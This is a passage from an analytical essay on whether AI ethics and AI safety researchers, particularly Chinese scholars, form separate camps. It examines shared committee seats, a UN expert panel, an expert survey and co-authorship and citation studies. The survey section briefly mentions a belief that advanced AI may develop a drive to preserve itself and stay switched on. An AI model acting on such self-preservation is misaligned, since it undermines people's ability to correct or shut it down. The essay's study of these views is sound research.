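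Two projects with a member in common may not share ideas either. Roytburg and Miller treat UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the *International AI Safety Report* as typical products of a divided field. They judge that the UNESCO text does not address long-term catastrophic risk and that the safety report largely neglects bias and fairness. Zeng says he joined a UNESCO expert group on AI ethics in 2020, and he later sat on the safety report's panel. If Roytburg and Miller are right about the texts, his membership in both groups did not bring the two sets of concerns together.

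A body with members from both fields is a different kind of evidence, because it depends on many people's careers. Such bodies also exist where the fields are split into camps. The UN scientific panel of 2026 includes Bengio, who warns of losing control of AI; Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner known for her work on disinformation; Sonia Livingstone, a British scholar of children's lives online; and Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher of technology. According to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*, the members' backgrounds range from core technical AI to safety, policy and ethics. UN officials presumably wanted that range, as anyone designing a broad advisory panel would.

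The panel also shares more members with the *International AI Safety Report* than expected by chance. Five of the report's 96 named contributors joined the 40-member panel: Bengio, Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. The size of the candidate pool is usually unknown, but here the UN chose from more than 2,600 people. If all 96 contributors had been candidates and the UN had drawn at random, the expected overlap would have been about 1.5, and the probability of five or more about 1.5%. If fewer of the 96 had been candidates, an overlap of five would have been even less likely.

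The five people with repeated appointments in this comparison come from Canada, Iran, Brazil, India and Germany, and none is Chinese. Zeng, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin all contributed to the safety report, but the two Chinese places on the panel went to others. Ravindran is the closest parallel to Zeng because he also works on responsible AI and advises on catastrophic risk. He founded the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and the Indian government nominated him for the safety report's panel.

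The subjects also overlap within individual speeches. Xinhua reported that Bengio, speaking at the Security Council in September 2026, named catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power as three major threats. Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors had raised the last of these when they criticized the pause letter, which Bengio had signed. A person can take up the other camp's concern while the two camps still disagree.

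People who share a committee may also leave each other's subjects alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share conferences, standards meetings or panels but talk past one another. Each side might state its priorities and avoid the hard questions, or the two might agree that one handles fairness and the other alignment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 72 papers of this type and 59 examples of what they call critical bridging, where researchers work through a disagreement and build something together. Most of the Chinese documents that list bias and loss of control without connecting them would probably count as coexistence.

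### What each explanation predicts

A fact supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that the overlap in China had a 95% chance of arising if there were no camps, and a 90% chance if camps existed but the state kept choosing the same senior people. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should then be about 51% confident that there are no camps. Now suppose that ordinary Chinese researchers wrote freely with colleagues from the other field, and that this had a 70% chance if there were no camps and a 10% chance if there were. From the same starting point, that person should be about 88% confident. Evidence about researchers without committee seats is therefore much more useful than finding another person who sits on committees in both fields.

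The three explanations from the start also address slightly different questions. Whether China has camps concerns how researchers behave. A small pool of candidates would explain who gets the seats, as would convergent selection, where several appointing bodies pass over other candidates and choose the same person. Either of these two explanations could be true whether or not the other researchers are divided.

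| Evidence | If China has no camps | If the pool is small | If selection is convergent | Data for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship | People without seats often write with colleagues from the other field | Hardly anybody without a seat has a record like Zeng's or Xue's | Several people without seats have similar records | Conference records include many Chinese authors, but nobody has sorted them by field |
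| Citation | Papers on bias and on loss of control often cite each other | Citations between the fields lead mostly to a few seat-holders | A scholar's citations rise after an appointment, compared with similar colleagues | Totals by country |
| Public criticism | Rare even in unofficial or anonymous settings | Critics may exist, but few have the standing for a seat | Rare among seat-holders, because selectors avoid critics | Scattered articles and interviews |
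| Funding | One grant often covers both subjects | Few people can compete for grants on governance | Grants follow appointments although others are qualified | Acknowledgements in individual papers |
| Junior careers | Students move easily between the subjects | New names appear as more students qualify | Qualified juniors wait until a selector or seat-holder notices them | Individual cases |

Public criticism looks like the easiest of these to check, and the record so far is mixed. Yang Qingfeng's team at Fudan criticised Concordia AI by name, but Chinese scholars usually disagree without naming anyone. This is hard to interpret because if ministries avoid appointing people who criticise others publicly, committee members will be polite whatever their colleagues think. Researchers who hope to be appointed also have a reason to be careful, so public quarrels could be rare well beyond the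 committees even if scholars disagree.

The most visible junior Chinese researcher who has worked on both subjects is Zeng's co-author Lu Enmeng, but Lu did so in Zeng's institutes. A stronger example would be a doctoral student who worked on fairness with one supervisor, moved to loss of control with another, and had no connection to anyone on a national committee.

### Looking for camps in experts' beliefs

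Researchers can also look for camps by asking people what they think instead of starting from committees. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses (about 10%). Participants rated nine statements about AI on a five-point scale, read one of four short texts, and then rated the statements again. Few changed their minds after the reading.

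Field then looked for statements that people tended to accept or reject together, linking any pair with a correlation of at least 0.25. The statements fell into two clusters. In one, which he calls "AI as controllable tool", people agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that catastrophic risk is overstated, and that humans can always switch off a badly behaved AI. In the other, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

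These are clusters of beliefs, and one person can hold beliefs from both. Before reading the text, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. The two shares add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want experts to work on it.

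Field also found that people who knew less about safety research worried less. More than six in ten had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on, or had only heard the name. But familiarity with the term had a correlation of only −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so one answer can account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. And people who already worry may be more likely to read about the subject.

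Field's survey probably included only seven or eight safety specialists. The percentages he gives for respondents' jobs fit a base of 86 people, and the safety specialists' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh. Most of them came through a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

The survey has two larger gaps for a study of Chinese scholars. Field did not offer "ethics researcher" as a job or ask respondents to rank bias against extinction, so his clusters are not the ethics and safety camps. One respondent did come close to the ethics camp's position, writing that the pressing danger was corporations using AI unethically rather than an evil AI. Field also collected no personal information, so nobody can tell how many respondents were Chinese, though a sample drawn largely from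 NeurIPS authors may well have included some.

### Looking for camps in publications

Publications offer much larger samples. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties linked authors from the same category, which is the closest thing to a direct measurement of camps. If they had counted only authors who wrote purely about safety or purely about ethics, random partnerships between groups of those sizes would have produced about 50%. They also found that neither shuffling the authors' labels nor randomly rewiring the network could explain a figure as high as 83.1%, so the separation is real.

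Roytburg and Miller found that the top 1% of authors by number of co-authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two communities, which they take as a sign of dependence on a few brokers. But the share was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so most of that concentration comes from the ordinary structure of co-authorship, in which a few prolific people connect everybody. A Chinese network that depended heavily on Zeng and Xue might therefore not be unusual.

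They also measured the share of author pairs connected by at most five links. It was 16.9% for pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. For two ethics researchers it was only 15.0%, so an ethicist in this network was slightly more likely to be that close to a safety researcher than to another ethicist. Within seven links, the difference between mixed pairs and the average for same-field pairs was not statistically significant.

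Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The model labelled 2,182 as safety and 4,226 as ethics. Safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers and overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva argues that the usual definition of AI safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe, and that it has excluded racism against Black people. None of the safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities.

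Only 63 of the safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, but that count alone is weak evidence of separate venues because those conferences published only 1,708 of the 69,290 papers. If safety papers had been distributed at random, about 54 would have appeared there, slightly fewer than the actual number. A random distribution is too low a baseline, though, since a conference about AI's effects on society ought to attract far more than its share of work on AI's dangers. Silva's method also assigned each paper only one main subject, so it could not identify papers that gave ethics and safety equal weight.

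Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at how AI ethics and AI safety papers treat each other's field. Three-quarters of the ethics papers never referred to AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers never referred to ethics. Among the papers that did refer to the other field, 5.5% of the ethics papers set out to discredit it, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately left out funding and the social life of the two communities, which they suspect may be the main causes of the hostility. Funding and social life are also two of the five kinds of evidence that could separate the explanations for China.

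### Where Chinese researchers appear in these studies

The conference studies almost certainly include Chinese authors, but nobody has counted them separately. Nine of the ten academic institutions with the most industry–academia papers at leading AI conferences were Chinese, according to *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Roytburg and Miller must have included many authors from such institutions among their 20,690, but they did not break down their results by country. Silva used titles and abstracts to compare fields, years and conferences, not countries.

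The safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sampled came partly from the websites of 35 labs and researchers. The only Chinese entry on that list is a pair of Tsinghua groups, one of which is the Institute for AI Industry Research, directed by Zhang Ya-Qin. A sample gathered this way would miss most Chinese safety work, and it would include work from Zeng's institutes only if that work appeared through other sources.

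The larger problem is that a study of English-language computing conferences would include plenty of Chinese engineers but few Chinese ethicists. Many of the Chinese scholars who write about AI ethics are philosophers, lawyers or political economists, and they publish much of their work in Chinese journals. The study would therefore miss Yang Qingfeng's article on superintelligence and Chen Yun's humanist manifesto. If it found hardly any hostility between the two groups, the most likely reason would be that it had left out the ethicists.

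Other datasets cover China better but do not record researchers' camps. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) links countries through co-authorship and citation in almost two million AI papers. Between 2017 and 2021, the United States had significant collaborations with 46 countries and China with 17. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' main foreign partner. It also counts joint papers on AI safety, which shows that researchers can at least identify which safety work comes from China.

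Wasil and Durgin come closest to estimating how common worry about extinction is, writing that "some influential minority of Chinese scholars" have expressed it. They relied on selected statements by scholars and officials, so "minority" is their impression, not a measured share. If they are right, a committee on which at least four of seven members have signed warnings about extreme risk is unrepresentative of Chinese scholars. The ministry may prefer scholars who worry about extreme risk, or IDAIS may look for its Chinese guests on ministry committees. The dates slightly support the second explanation, because all four joined the committee years before IDAIS existed.

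Most of the data for a better test already exist. A researcher could take the Chinese-affiliated authors from the conference records, add articles from Chinese journals, label each as ethics, safety or both, and compare the share of same-field partnerships with the share under shuffled labels. Repeating this without the committee members would show how much of the mixing between fields depends on them. In Roytburg and Miller's network, removing the 100 best-connected authors raised the same-field share by only 2.7 percentage points. If the Chinese share were near the chance level with and without Zeng, Xue and their colleagues, that would be strong evidence against separate camps. If it were low with them and high without them, a few well-placed people would be connecting two otherwise separate communities.

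It would take a comparison group to tell whether the same scholars hold several seats because the pool is small or because the appointing bodies tend to choose the same people. *Is the panel fair?* (2024) makes a similar comparison for research assessments in Italy, checking panel members' co-authors and shared affiliations against those of a control panel. For China, the control group would be scholars with similar seniority and publications who have never held a seat. If nobody could assemble such a group, the pool would be small. If it were easy to assemble, selection would be the better explanation. The comparison would still leave out how well candidates speak English and whether officials trust them, which are two of the things that matter most to the people making the appointments.
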